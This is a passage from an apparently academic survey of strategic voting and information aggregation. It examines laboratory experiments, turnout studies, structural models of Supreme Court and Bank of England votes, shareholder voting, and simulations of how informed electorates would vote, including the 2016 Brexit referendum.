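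Seeing other people's votes might help, as it did with the computers. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* notes that a juror who has watched several votes go against her own evidence is more likely to notice that her vote could be decisive than one who votes at the same time as the others. Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed in 2000 that, in theory, voting in turn can produce the same equilibrium as voting at once. If subjects behave differently in the two cases, it is because they have to imagine the other votes when voting at once but can see earlier votes when voting in turn. Committee members who vote in turn around a table get this help, while voters in a secret ballot on a single day do not, though opinion polls might provide some of it.

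### From twenty voters to a million

The largest election with partisans had 33 votes, 12 of them cast by the experimenters. With six partisans, a single vote for B could affect the result about one time in twenty, compared with less than one in a trillion in the earlier electorate of 100,001. Voters in a national election have much less reason to think about ties than the subjects did, whether that reason is money or curiosity.

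In noisy-choice models, λ measures how strongly voters respond to differences in expected payoff. If λ stayed the same as the electorate grew, the expected gain from voting correctly would shrink towards zero and everyone, including partisans, would end up voting at random. Real partisans do not, so something other than their effect on the result must govern how they vote. The experiments measure behaviour in elections small enough for a vote's effect on the result to matter to voters, and do not show what governs voting in larger ones.

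Consistent errors also matter more in larger electorates. At the rates observed in the group of 21 with 12 partisans and a prior of one half, A would get about 15.3 votes in β and B about 12.8. B can still win a small election by chance, but if an electorate of 33,000 divided in the same proportions, A would win in β almost every time. The share of correct decisions in the laboratory therefore overstates how well the same people would do in large numbers if the wrong option gets more votes on average, and understates it if the right option does.

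Subjects also knew how many partisans there were, how likely each person was to be informed and how often a signal was right, which voters seldom know. In theory, uncertainty about the partisans alone is enough to make large elections fail, and an experiment that announces their number cannot test how people vote without knowing it. Subjects also played thirty or more rounds under the same rules and quickly learned the results, whereas a referendum on a trade agreement happens once and voters may never learn whether they were right.

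The payments that set each subject's preferences also remove much of what makes real elections hard. Independents, who are all paid the same for a correct decision, have no party loyalty, no reason to doubt the experimenter's account of their interests, and nobody trying to change their minds. In the larger study, partisans were only a number of votes in the instructions, so independents had no reason to like or resent them. Someone who willingly offsets 12 automatic votes in the laboratory might be less willing to vote for a party she dislikes because the other one has more loyal supporters.

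## What records of real votes show

Nobody records what each voter in a real election knew, so researchers either look for an event that informed some voters but not others, or infer from a long series of votes what the voters probably knew.

### Skipped ballot items

*The Swing Voter's Curse*, by Feddersen and Pesendorfer, opens with figures from Illinois in 1994. The state had 6.1 million registered voters. About 3.1 million voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. At least 31 per cent of those who voted for governor therefore left the amendment blank, although they were already at the polls. Fatigue from a long ballot doesn't explain the blanks, because Illinois prints constitutional proposals first.

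The count rules out the effort of getting to the polls as the reason people abstained, but it doesn't show that they were deferring to better-informed voters. They may have abstained because reading a legal text takes effort even in the booth, or because they had no opinion and so would get no satisfaction from expressing one.

McMurray designed his 2010 study to distinguish deference from simpler motives. In John Matsusaka's theory of voting costs, a well-informed person is surer which candidate she prefers, so she has more to gain from voting and will bear a higher cost to do it. Only her own information matters in that theory, whereas under the swing voter's curse other people's information matters too. McMurray used 6,168 survey responses from Americans who had voted for president in states that also had a race for governor or senator on the ballot. He ranked how well informed each respondent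 was relative to others from the same state and year, and looked at who had skipped the race for governor or senator.

Among people with equal schooling, those who ranked higher in education within their state were more likely to vote. Moving from the bottom to the top of a state's ranking raised the probability of voting by about 22 percentage points for education, 21 for age and 12 for income. With rank held constant, absolute levels of education, age and income had no significant effect. Neither the cost of travelling nor Matsusaka's theory predicts this effect of rank.

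McMurray's test has weak points. Some of the state rankings rest on as few as 15 respondents, though the results hold when he requires 40. He assumes that each extra level of schooling has the same effect, apart from the curve built into his statistical model. If the effect levels off or accelerates, the difference could appear as an effect of rank. Campaigns may also court the better-educated people in each state, which would raise their voting for reasons unrelated to deference. Finally, the survey's staff checked public records and found that 30 per cent of non-voters had claimed to vote. McMurray's results for general-election turnout are much the same with the checked records, but the check does not cover skipped races.

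Evidence on close elections favours the theory that people abstain because voting is costly, which predicts higher turnout when people expect a close race. In the 1996 model, a smaller gap between the two groups of partisans instead increases abstention. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2017), in *Polls, the Press, and Political Participation*, found that closer Swiss referendums had higher turnout only when there were polls to show people that the vote would be close. This is hard to explain without some cost of voting. The two theories are compatible, however, since costs may affect whether people go to the polls, while the swing voter's curse may affect which contests they skip once there.

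### Does information bring people out to vote?

Better-educated people vote more. Raymond Wolfinger and Steven Rosenstone estimated in 1980 that four more years of schooling raised an American's probability of voting by 4 to 13 percentage points. But people who intend to vote have a reason to inform themselves, so the causation may run the other way.

*The Effect of Information on Voter Turnout* (Lassen, 2005) studies a Copenhagen referendum on decentralising the city's government. Four of the city's fifteen districts had already tried the scheme in a pilot project. Their residents had seen it at work because of where they lived, whether or not they took an interest in politics. Using survey data, Lassen estimated that being informed had a sizeable and statistically significant effect on the probability of voting. *The Psychologist* reports that the effect held whatever people's wealth, education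 or interest in politics.

The estimate is valid only if the pilot affected turnout through information alone. Residents of the pilot districts may have had local services or offices to defend, which would give them a reason to vote even if they had learned nothing. There were only four such districts, so anything else unusual they shared could also distort the comparison. Lassen counted people as informed if they had an opinion on decentralisation, which may reflect how much they cared as well as what they knew.

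Even if the estimate is right, it fits both theories, because an informed resident is more certain of what she wants and has less reason to fear overriding someone who knows better. The swing voter's curse also predicts that people outside the pilot districts would be more willing to leave the decision to those inside. If the city added all the votes together, part of the turnout gap would come from abstention outside the pilot districts, and the pilot would have raised total turnout by less than the gap suggests. A comparison between districts cannot separate this abstention from higher turnout inside the pilot districts.

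Other field studies have the same limitation. Høgh and Larsen, in *Can Information Increase Turnout in European Parliament Elections?*, studied Danish first-time voters in 2014, some of whom had attended a one-day workshop on the European Union. Those who attended knew more and were more likely to vote, but the day could also have made them feel they ought to vote. Houser, Morton and Stratman, in *Turned Off or Turned Out?*, cite Matthew Gentzkow's finding that turnout in congressional elections fell as television reached American counties and people read fewer newspapers, which had covered the candidates more than television did. Either theory would also predict that decline.

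### What judges have in common

Courts and committees often publish each member's vote. A judge may vote against the plaintiff because she needs a lot of convincing or because the evidence looked weak to her, and the vote alone doesn't show which. Nobody publishes the right answers, so researchers can't simply count her mistakes. In structural estimation, they instead assume a model of how members vote and find the values of bias and information that make the recorded votes most likely.

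A simple case shows where the information about accuracy comes from. Suppose that the law favours each side in half of all cases, and that three judges err independently and are equally accurate whichever side is right. Two judges with accuracies q₁ and q₂ agree with probability

q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

If q is the probability that a judge is right and c = 2q − 1, then twice the rate at which judges 1 and 2 agree, minus one, equals c₁c₂. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree in 68 per cent of cases, and each agrees with judge 3 in 62 per cent. Then c₁c₂ = 0.36 and c₁c₃ = c₂c₃ = 0.24, which gives c₁ = c₂ = 0.6 and c₃ = 0.4, so the judges are right 80, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. Two judges would not be enough to work out these accuracies, because an agreement rate of 68 per cent fits accuracies of 80 and 80 per cent as well as 95 and 70 per cent.

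This calculation uses no information about which rulings were correct. It takes the state to be whatever best explains why the judges vote alike. If all three ignored the law and tended to favour the smaller company, the calculation would give the same accuracies, but "right" would mean "for the smaller company". If they all misread a statute in the same way, the calculation would count their shared error as correct.

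Iaryczower and Shum (2012), in *The Value of Information in the Court*, applied a fuller version to US Supreme Court cases from 1953 to the 2008 term in which all nine justices voted. They let a justice's accuracy depend on which side the law favours, and used the characteristics of each case and justice to explain some of the variation. The table gives their estimates for four justices between 1994 and 2004, in economic cases between private parties that depended on the meaning of a statute and in which the lower courts had agreed. The last two columns give the threshold of doubt. Here, a justice would rule for the plaintiff if the probability that the law favours the plaintiff were above this threshold.

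| Justice | Right when the law favours the plaintiff | Right when it favours the defendant | Threshold, if sincere | Threshold, if strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breyer | 93% | 86% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Thomas | 93% | 89% | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Souter | 89% | 88% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Stevens | 82% | 84% | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The accuracies come directly from the pattern of votes, so they are the same whether the justices vote sincerely or as if their votes were pivotal. The thresholds depend on which of these the justices do. Iaryczower and Shum found that the ideology and qualifications of a justice's colleagues helped predict her votes in criminal and basic-rights cases, but not in economic ones. They take this as a sign of strategic voting, but it could also mean that colleagues persuade one another.

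The thresholds also depend on the estimated prior, the probability that the law favours the plaintiff before anyone studies the case, so errors in the prior would also cause errors in the thresholds. In basic-rights cases like those in the table, Antonin Scalia's threshold under sincere voting is 0.45. It rises to 0.76 when the federal government is the plaintiff and falls to 0.26 when it is the defendant. The other eight justices' thresholds move by similar amounts. The prior also rises, from 0.57 to 0.78, when the government is the plaintiff, and falls to 0.36 when it is the defendant. Iaryczower and Shum acknowledge that the prior reflects the Court's choice of which cases to hear as well as the justices' beliefs.

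Their main result is that in about 44 per cent of cases a justice votes differently from how she would have voted without information about the case. The rate is 38 per cent in basic-rights cases and 48 per cent in economic ones. It is not a clean measure of open-mindedness, because it also depends on which side a justice leans towards at the start. Suppose the law favours the plaintiff in 66 per cent of cases, and two justices always discover which side it favours. The one who starts out leaning towards the plaintiff changes her mind in 34 per cent of cases, and the one who starts out leaning towards the defendant does so in 66 per cent. In economic cases, the rate is 63 per cent for Harold Burton, who needed to be 75 per cent sure before ruling for a plaintiff, and 35 per cent for Stephen Breyer, who had better information.

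The estimated error rates for the whole Court are very low, with the majority getting the law wrong in less than 2 per cent of basic-rights cases of this type from the later Burger years onwards. These estimates assume that the justices err independently. If nine justices were each independently right 87 per cent of the time, roughly the average for economic cases in 1994–2004, 29 per cent of decisions would be unanimous and 10 per cent would be 5–4 or 6–3. The actual shares in all economic cases since 1953 are 42 and 34 per cent. The comparison is rough because those cases are more varied, but one would expect more unanimous and more narrow decisions if some cases are easy and others divide the justices along ideological lines.

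*The Supreme Court's Pro-Wealthy Bias Is Growing* (2026), an analysis of 9,341 cases by the advocacy group Roosevelt Forward, found that by 2022 the average Republican-appointed justice voted for the side favoured by the wealthy about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for the average Democratic-appointed justice. These figures do not show how much of the gap comes from bias and how much from differences in information, but independent errors unrelated to party would not produce such a gap.

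Iaryczower and Shum also tested whether justices pool their information before they vote. If they did, two justices would disagree only because their thresholds differ, so whenever they disagreed in similar cases, the same one would always favour the plaintiff. In 41 similar basic-rights cases between 1994 and 2004, 34 of the 36 pairs of justices disagreed at least once in each direction. This is evidence against full pooling, unless the cases were less alike than their classification suggests. For example, one justice might be more favourable to plaintiffs in free-speech cases and another in discrimination cases.

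They simulated a Court that needed all nine votes to rule for the plaintiff, and found that it made many more errors than under majority rule. At the voting rates estimated for economic cases in 1994–2004, a plaintiff with the law on her side would win all nine votes only 32 per cent of the time. Strategic justices would adjust their votes to the rule, but the simulated Court would still make more errors than under majority rule. This agrees with the theory of unanimous juries, but the Court has never used the rule, so the result depends on the model's account of how justices would respond.

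### Setting interest rates

Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, used the same method on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee. The committee has five internal members, who are Bank executives, and four external members. Each votes for the rate she thinks best. At least one member dissented in 64 per cent of the 142 meetings between June 1997 and March 2009. In the model, the state is whether the economy calls for the higher or the lower of two rates. Hansen and colleagues used a Reuters survey of economists and the prices of options on interest rates to estimate what members believed before using their own judgement.

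If members vote sincerely, an internal member votes for the higher rate when she thinks there is at least a 35 per cent chance that it is right, while an external member needs to think the chance is at least 66 per cent. Internal members also have more precise information. When the two states are equally likely, a single internal member is right about 90 per cent of the time and a single external member about 81 per cent. A committee of five internal members is about nine percentage points more accurate than one internal member, and four more members add only one to three points. It would take about 30 people who were each right 69 per cent of the time to match those five.

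The estimated difference in preferences almost disappears under the assumption that members vote strategically, with thresholds of 46 per cent for internal members and 49 per cent for external ones. The same votes are therefore consistent with either a committee divided between hawks and doves or one whose members want nearly the same thing. To choose between the two, Hansen and colleagues estimated the sincere and strategic models on part of the data and used each to predict the remaining votes. The sincere model's average error was smaller, but only by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

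Some of the data also come from the researchers' assumptions. When a vote was unanimous, nobody recorded which other rate the committee had considered, so Hansen and colleagues used the two rates that the surveyed economists thought most likely. The survey and the options prices predict what the committee will do, not what it should do. Later inflation would not show which rate was right either, because it depends partly on the rate the committee chose. A member who begins with a different view of the economy also looks the same as one with different preferences.

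These limits matter most for the advice on committee size. All nine members receive the same staff briefings and may be misled together, so the finding that five experts are nearly always right accounts only for errors they do not share.

### Do shareholders allow for the voting rule?

Company votes offer a more direct test of strategic voting, because the share of votes a proposal needs varies. In *Do Shareholders Vote Strategically?*, Maug and Rydqvist (2009) concluded that shareholders largely offset high vote requirements by adjusting how they vote. In their 2003 working paper of the same title, they examined 14,548 proposals that managers of large American companies put to shareholders between 1994 and 2003. All but 527 needed only a simple majority.

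Their model assumes that all shareholders want the company's value to rise but have different evidence about whether a proposal would raise it. If shareholders vote sincerely, the proportion voting in favour does not depend on the majority required. If they vote strategically, they are more willing to vote in favour when the required majority is larger, as in the earlier example of a two-thirds majority.

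Support rose with the required share. Proposals that needed two thirds of the vote got about 3.5 percentage points more support than those that needed half, and proposals that needed four fifths got 6.3 points more. The extra votes carried an estimated 74 of the 527 proposals that would otherwise have failed. Support rose more steeply when Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that sells voting advice, had recommended a vote against, as the model also predicts, but that difference is only just statistically significant. The pass rate was less than half a point lower under a two-thirds rule than under a simple majority.

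However, voting rules differ by type of proposal. At companies on the two main traditional exchanges, pay plans made up about 72 per cent of the proposals that Maug and Rydqvist could classify by type, but only 10 of about 400 votes that needed more than a simple majority. Most of the others concerned mergers, new shares or changes to company charters. In one group of otherwise similar votes, pay plans got 84 per cent support and mergers and other restructurings got 97 per cent. The main regression controls for how companies count votes, whether brokers may vote for absent clients and how many shares insiders own, but not for the type of proposal. Some of the 3.5 points may therefore reflect what shareholders were voting on.

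Managers also choose what to propose and when. If they respond to a strict rule by holding back doubtful proposals or campaigning harder for them, support will be higher and the pass rate will stay steady even if every shareholder votes sincerely. A steady pass rate is also weak evidence because average support was well above 80 per cent in most groups, so a two-thirds rule seldom changed the outcome.

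The estimates give little information about how much shareholders know. In one version of the model, the estimated chance that a shareholder's signal is wrong was 50 per cent, with a wide margin of error. An error rate of 50 per cent would make the signals worthless. The assumption that shareholders all want the same thing is also doubtful. *Free riders and Underdogs* treats them as partisans and cites research finding that disagreement among shareholders is widespread. If an investor always backs the managers, their vote for a proposal is not evidence that the proposal is good.

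## What surveys suggest informed electorates would choose

Election surveys can record both what people know and how they voted, whereas researchers who study judges or shareholders have to infer those voters' knowledge from their votes. Political scientists use the survey answers to estimate how everyone would have voted if they had known as much as the best-informed respondents. For mass elections, in which voters want different things, this estimate is the nearest available measure of the informed majority choice.

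### How to simulate an informed electorate

The method has four steps.

1. Give each respondent a knowledge score, usually from a quiz on matters such as which office a named politician holds or what a party stands for. Researchers can simply count correct answers, or use a statistical model that allows for some questions being harder than others.
2. Fit a model that predicts each person's vote from her score and from characteristics such as age, education and income. The effect of knowledge should be free to differ between social groups.
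3. Raise every score to the maximum, leave everything else about the person unchanged, and use the model to predict her vote again.
4. Add up the predictions, weighted so that the sample matches the population, and compare the total with the real result.

Suppose a country votes on a trade agreement, and industrial workers like it more as they learn about it while farmers like it less. If k is 1 for a well-informed person and 0 for anyone else, the model for each group is

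ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bk,

where p is the probability of voting for the agreement. In the table, b is 0.85 for the industrial workers and −0.69 for the farmers.

| Group | Share of electorate | Well informed | Support among the less informed | Support among the well informed | Actual support | Simulated support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial workers | 60% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 58% | 70% |
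| Farmers | 40% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 37% | 25% |
| Everyone | 100% | 32% | | | 49.6% | 52.0% |

Support in each group is 12 points away from its informed level, but the errors run in opposite directions, so total support is only 2.4 points too low. That is still enough to defeat an agreement that an informed majority would accept. Informing only the farmers would push total support further from its informed level. If 40 per cent of them were well informed, as among the industrial workers, their errors would cancel less of the industrial workers' errors, and support would fall to 48.4 per cent.

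### Elections and a referendum

Larry Bartels's *Uninformed votes* (1996) applied the method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, measuring respondents' knowledge by interviewers' ratings instead of a quiz. On average, a person's probability of voting for a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been if they were fully informed. Much of this cancelled out in the national totals, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have done with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

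Political scientists had argued that poorly informed people can use shortcuts such as party labels and endorsements to vote as if they were well informed. Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter?*, describes actual votes as about halfway between coin tosses and fully informed votes, so on his estimate the shortcuts make up for about half the effect of voters' missing information.

Effects in other countries are of similar size. *As We Like It* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, 2023) reports that simulating informed voters moved a party's share by 2.3 points on average in six Canadian elections, and gave the parties of the right an average net gain of 2.7 points in six Swedish ones. In three elections to the European Parliament the average was 3.5 points. Informed voters did not consistently favour one side across these countries. *Why information matters in politics*, a guide to the method, reports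 that the outcome would probably have been different in one of the Canadian elections and two of the Swedish ones. The effects on single parties can be much larger. In one Danish case, support for the Conservatives would almost have doubled if voters had been twice as well informed.

The largest estimated effect on a result is for the 2016 British referendum, in which 51.9 per cent voted to leave the European Union. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen used a 2017 survey of 2,067 people that included six knowledge questions. They counted respondents as fully informed if they reached the score for six correct answers, which 26 per cent did. The simulated Leave vote of a fully informed electorate is 41.3 per cent, or 42.2 per cent if the model also accounts for party support. They prefer the first figure because knowledge may affect which party a person supports, in which case holding party fixed would leave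 out part of its effect on the vote.

About 540 respondents counted as informed, so sampling error is a few points and cannot explain a ten-point gap. But Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen compared the model's prediction for an informed electorate with the official result, not with the model's prediction at people's actual levels of knowledge. If survey respondents were more likely than the electorate to report a Remain vote, and the survey's weights did not correct for this, some of the gap would not be due to information.

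*Are Brexit Supporters Ignorant?*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, describes a study that found no consistent difference in overall knowledge between Leave and Remain voters. This finding and the simulation can both be right. Suppose half the electorate is young and half is old. Among the young, 20 per cent are informed, and Leave gets 34 per cent of the informed vote and 44 per cent of the uninformed vote. Among the old, 60 per cent are informed, and Leave gets 58 per cent of the informed vote and 68 per cent of the uninformed vote. Overall, Leave gets 52 per cent among both informed and uninformed voters. Within each age group, however, informed people are ten points less likely to vote Leave, and if everyone were informed, Leave would get 46 per cent.

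Leave voters were older on average, and older people do better on these quizzes. In the British data used in *Why information matters in politics*, people over 65 scored almost one standard deviation higher than people aged 26 to 35 of the same sex and with similar education and income. The simulated result therefore depends on which characteristics the model holds fixed.

### Informed people are different people

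Educated, older and richer people know more about politics, and they also vote differently for reasons other than knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen deal with this partly by weighting each informed person by one divided by their chance of being informed. In the example with two age groups, that chance is 20 per cent for young people and 60 per cent for old people, so each informed young person gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and each informed old person gets 1/0.6, or 1.67. The two age groups then count equally among the informed, and the informed Leave share is 46 per cent instead of 52.

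Weighting can adjust only for characteristics that the survey recorded. People who can answer questions about politics may also be more interested in it, more trusting of experts or more attached to a party. These traits could affect their votes regardless of what they know, so teaching uninformed people the same facts might not lead them to vote the same way. Informed people may also use what they know to defend views they already hold, in which case the simulated electorate would be better at arguing but no closer to the truth.

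Corrections for such differences have often cut the estimated effect of information to between a half and a quarter of its size. If the same applied to the British referendum, the simulated Leave vote would be 46.6 per cent if the effect were cut to a half and about 49 per cent if it were cut to a quarter. Remain would still win, but in the second case by less than the sampling error. The usual statistical evidence that knowledge matters is also weaker than it looks. In American surveys from 1992 to 2008, a model that replaced a respondent's knowledge with the number of adults in her household, which hardly anyone would expect to affect votes, still significantly improved the prediction of votes in three of five elections.

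Sekhon compared poorly informed citizens with closely matched better-informed ones and reached a more favourable conclusion about established democracies. The two groups vote much alike there, but they vote differently in new democracies. One plausible reason is that voters can use party labels as a shortcut only once the parties have a record. This would also explain why information has a larger effect in a referendum than in a general election, since the options in a referendum often have no record and may divide parties internally.

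Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen reply to a related objection, that the referendum campaign offered plenty of information and failed to change minds. They say their estimate concerns what people would have chosen if they had known more, which can differ from what people choose after somebody tries to inform them. That is a fair point about what the simulation means, but it makes the estimate harder to check, because the obvious check is to try to inform people.

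### Giving people the facts

The most direct way to test whether information changes policy preferences is to give it to people chosen at random. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) combined survey analysis with experiments of this kind, using facts such as whether the crime rate was rising or falling and the share of the federal budget that goes to foreign aid. These facts significantly changed what people wanted the government to do. Because the recipients were chosen at random, interest in politics and trust in experts cannot explain the difference.

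Gilens also found that general quizzes are a poor measure of whether people know the facts that bear on a policy. Someone may be able to name the Chief Justice and still believe that crime is rising when it is falling. The new facts had the most effect on people with the most general knowledge. A simulation that gives everyone a top score on a general quiz therefore produces an electorate that is still mistaken about many policies, and the people it treats as fully informed are the most likely to change their minds when they learn more.

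Learning a fact in an interview doesn't necessarily change how someone votes. Pickard found that exposure to a leaflet about the referendum, which British households received in the post, lowered the probability of voting Leave by three percentage points. The effect was larger for people who saw few other sources, and those exposed changed their beliefs about the disputed issues. The leaflet came from the government and argued for Remain, so the estimate also includes the influence of an interested party. The effect is close to a quarter of the simulated one, but it comes from a single leaflet sent to voters who had other sources, so full information could have a larger effect.

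In field experiments, giving voters neutral information often has no measurable effect. Thad Dunning and colleagues coordinated seven randomised trials in six countries of campaigns that told voters about their politicians' performance, and found no overall effect on how people voted. According to *Researchers study impact of information on voters* (2019), a press release about the project, information is more likely to matter if it is salient, local and about particular politicians whose performance voters know too little about. The trials covered short campaigns, in places where voters may have had stronger reasons for their choice than a politician's record, so they are better evidence about the effects of leaflets and meetings than about how an electorate that had known the facts for years would vote.

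### Opinions on policy

Elections offer voters a few parties, while surveys ask about dozens of separate policies, but this difference hardly mattered in Miller's analysis of American survey data. He worked out which side would win a referendum on each issue, and which would win an election if people voted for the candidate they thought was closer to them on that issue. The results seldom differed much, even though people wanted different things and many were wrong about where the candidates stood.

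That exercise takes people's opinions about each issue as given. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, asked whether better information would change the opinions themselves, and simulated informed answers to policy questions in the American surveys of 1988 and 1992. The balance of opinion often shifted by several points, partly because the average respondent knew little and partly because some social groups knew much less than others. Polls give full weight to a badly informed group's answers, which may not reflect what its members would want if they were better informed, so Althaus concludes that polls often misrepresent the mix of views in a society.

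So the small errors Miller finds are compatible with the larger ones Althaus finds. Voters may be good at finding the candidate who agrees with them and still hold opinions they would change if they knew more.

These effects may be getting smaller. *Why information matters in politics* reports that between 2004 and 2016 the effect of information on Americans' party preferences declined, as did its effect on their views about immigration, gun laws and adoption by same-sex couples. It attributes this to facts coming to matter less in politics. But the gap between informed and uninformed people would also narrow if the uninformed got better at following cues from their own side, in which case elections would aggregate information better than before.

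### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll, a method developed by the Stanford University political scientist James Fishkin, informs an actual sample of the public instead of using the statistical model. The organisers survey a random sample of people, bring them together for a weekend with balanced briefing papers, small group discussions and a chance to question experts from both sides, and then ask the same questions again.

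In September 2019 Fishkin and colleagues held a deliberative poll in Texas called America in One Room. More than 500 registered voters from across the United States discussed immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the country fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government-funded bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at the same times without attending, and their opinions changed far less, so news events cannot explain the shifts.

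These changes are several times larger than the simulated ones, partly because the participants received arguments about specific proposals, which general quizzes do not measure. But the participants also spent four days with people from the other party, and comparing them with a control group that stayed at home cannot separate the effect of what they learned from the effects of meeting opponents or wanting to seem reasonable. People willing to travel across the country to discuss politics may also be easier to persuade than those who refuse.

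On the proposals that divided them most, Republicans and Democrats mostly moved closer together. If the same news commonly moved voters in opposite directions, informing people should have driven the parties further apart. However, the division that matters in the theory need not follow party lines, and a weekend about national policy is poorly suited to detecting conflicts such as the one between two districts that both want a new school.

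### What counts as informed

The results also depend on the quiz. In *Why information matters in politics*, 46 per cent of respondents answered all four easy questions correctly and so counted as informed, compared with 26 per cent in Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen's survey. A simulated electorate in which everyone gets full marks on an easy quiz is only moderately informed. A harder quiz comes closer to full information, but fewer respondents get full marks, which leaves less data for estimating how such an electorate would vote.

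Researchers usually count "don't know" as a wrong answer. Someone who guesses at four true-or-false questions has a one-in-sixteen chance of getting them all right, while an equally ignorant person who answers "don't know" has none. In the British data, men scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than women of similar age, education and income, perhaps partly because men were more willing to guess. Weith used simulations to study how a quiz's reliability affects the size of information effects. In the trade example, if a fifth of the industrial workers with top scores were lucky guessers who voted like the less informed, measured support among the "informed" would be 66 per cent instead of 70, so the simulation would understate the effect of information.

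Ahlstrom-Vij nevertheless argues that there is enough of a case to investigate "modelled democracy", in which everyone votes and a statistical model then estimates what the public would have chosen if informed. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen add that simulated results treat poorer groups more fairly than raw votes do, because those groups are less informed on average and so less likely to vote for what they would want on reflection. This is a reasonable diagnosis, but using simulated results to decide elections would give partisans a reason to learn the quiz answers or misreport who they are, much like the voters who pose as somebody else under ballots designed to elicit evidence.

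### What the gap says about the theory

A fully informed voter in the theory knows the state of the world, whereas a fully informed respondent in a simulation has only answered some questions about politics correctly. In 2016 such a respondent may have known who the Foreign Secretary was, but she did not know what leaving the European Union would do to the economy. If a forecast had misled every well-informed person, the simulated electorate would have been misled too. The simulation therefore estimates what an electorate would choose with more evidence, which may differ from what it would choose with all the evidence.

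The method also assumes that people vote on their own opinions, and this assumption matters most for the size of the gap. In the earlier example with 36 per cent partisans of A and 28 per cent partisans of B, B wins in β with 52.4 per cent of the votes cast. If one in ten partisans is well informed, as one in ten independents is, a survey researcher would find that 64 per cent of informed people voted for B and would report an information effect of nearly 12 points, even though the election picked the right alternative. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen treat anything over about three points as substantial.

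If the uninformed independents split evenly instead of offsetting the partisans, A wins in β with 52.2 per cent, and the same researcher would report a gap of 16 points. This gap is similar to the one in the first election, but the second election chose the wrong alternative. What matters for the theory is whether the simulation changes the winner, not how much it changes the vote shares.

Surveys suggest that better-informed voters would have elected the same winner in five of the six Canadian elections and four of the six Swedish ones. This is only mild support for the theory, since some of those elections would have had the same winner whatever the voters learned. An election that A would win in every state also looks right when the state is α, and a survey taken after one election covers only the state that occurred.

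The British referendum is harder to reconcile with information aggregation. In the equilibria that aggregate information, informing everyone would widen the winner's lead, but in the simulation it reverses the result. If even a quarter of the estimated effect is real, uninformed voters did not offset one another's errors well enough, even with 33 million ballots cast. Bartels's estimate that incumbents received a bonus of almost five points is also hard to reconcile with it. Because the bonus recurred over two decades, strategic voters could have predicted it and compensated, as they would for partisan votes, but American voters apparently did not.
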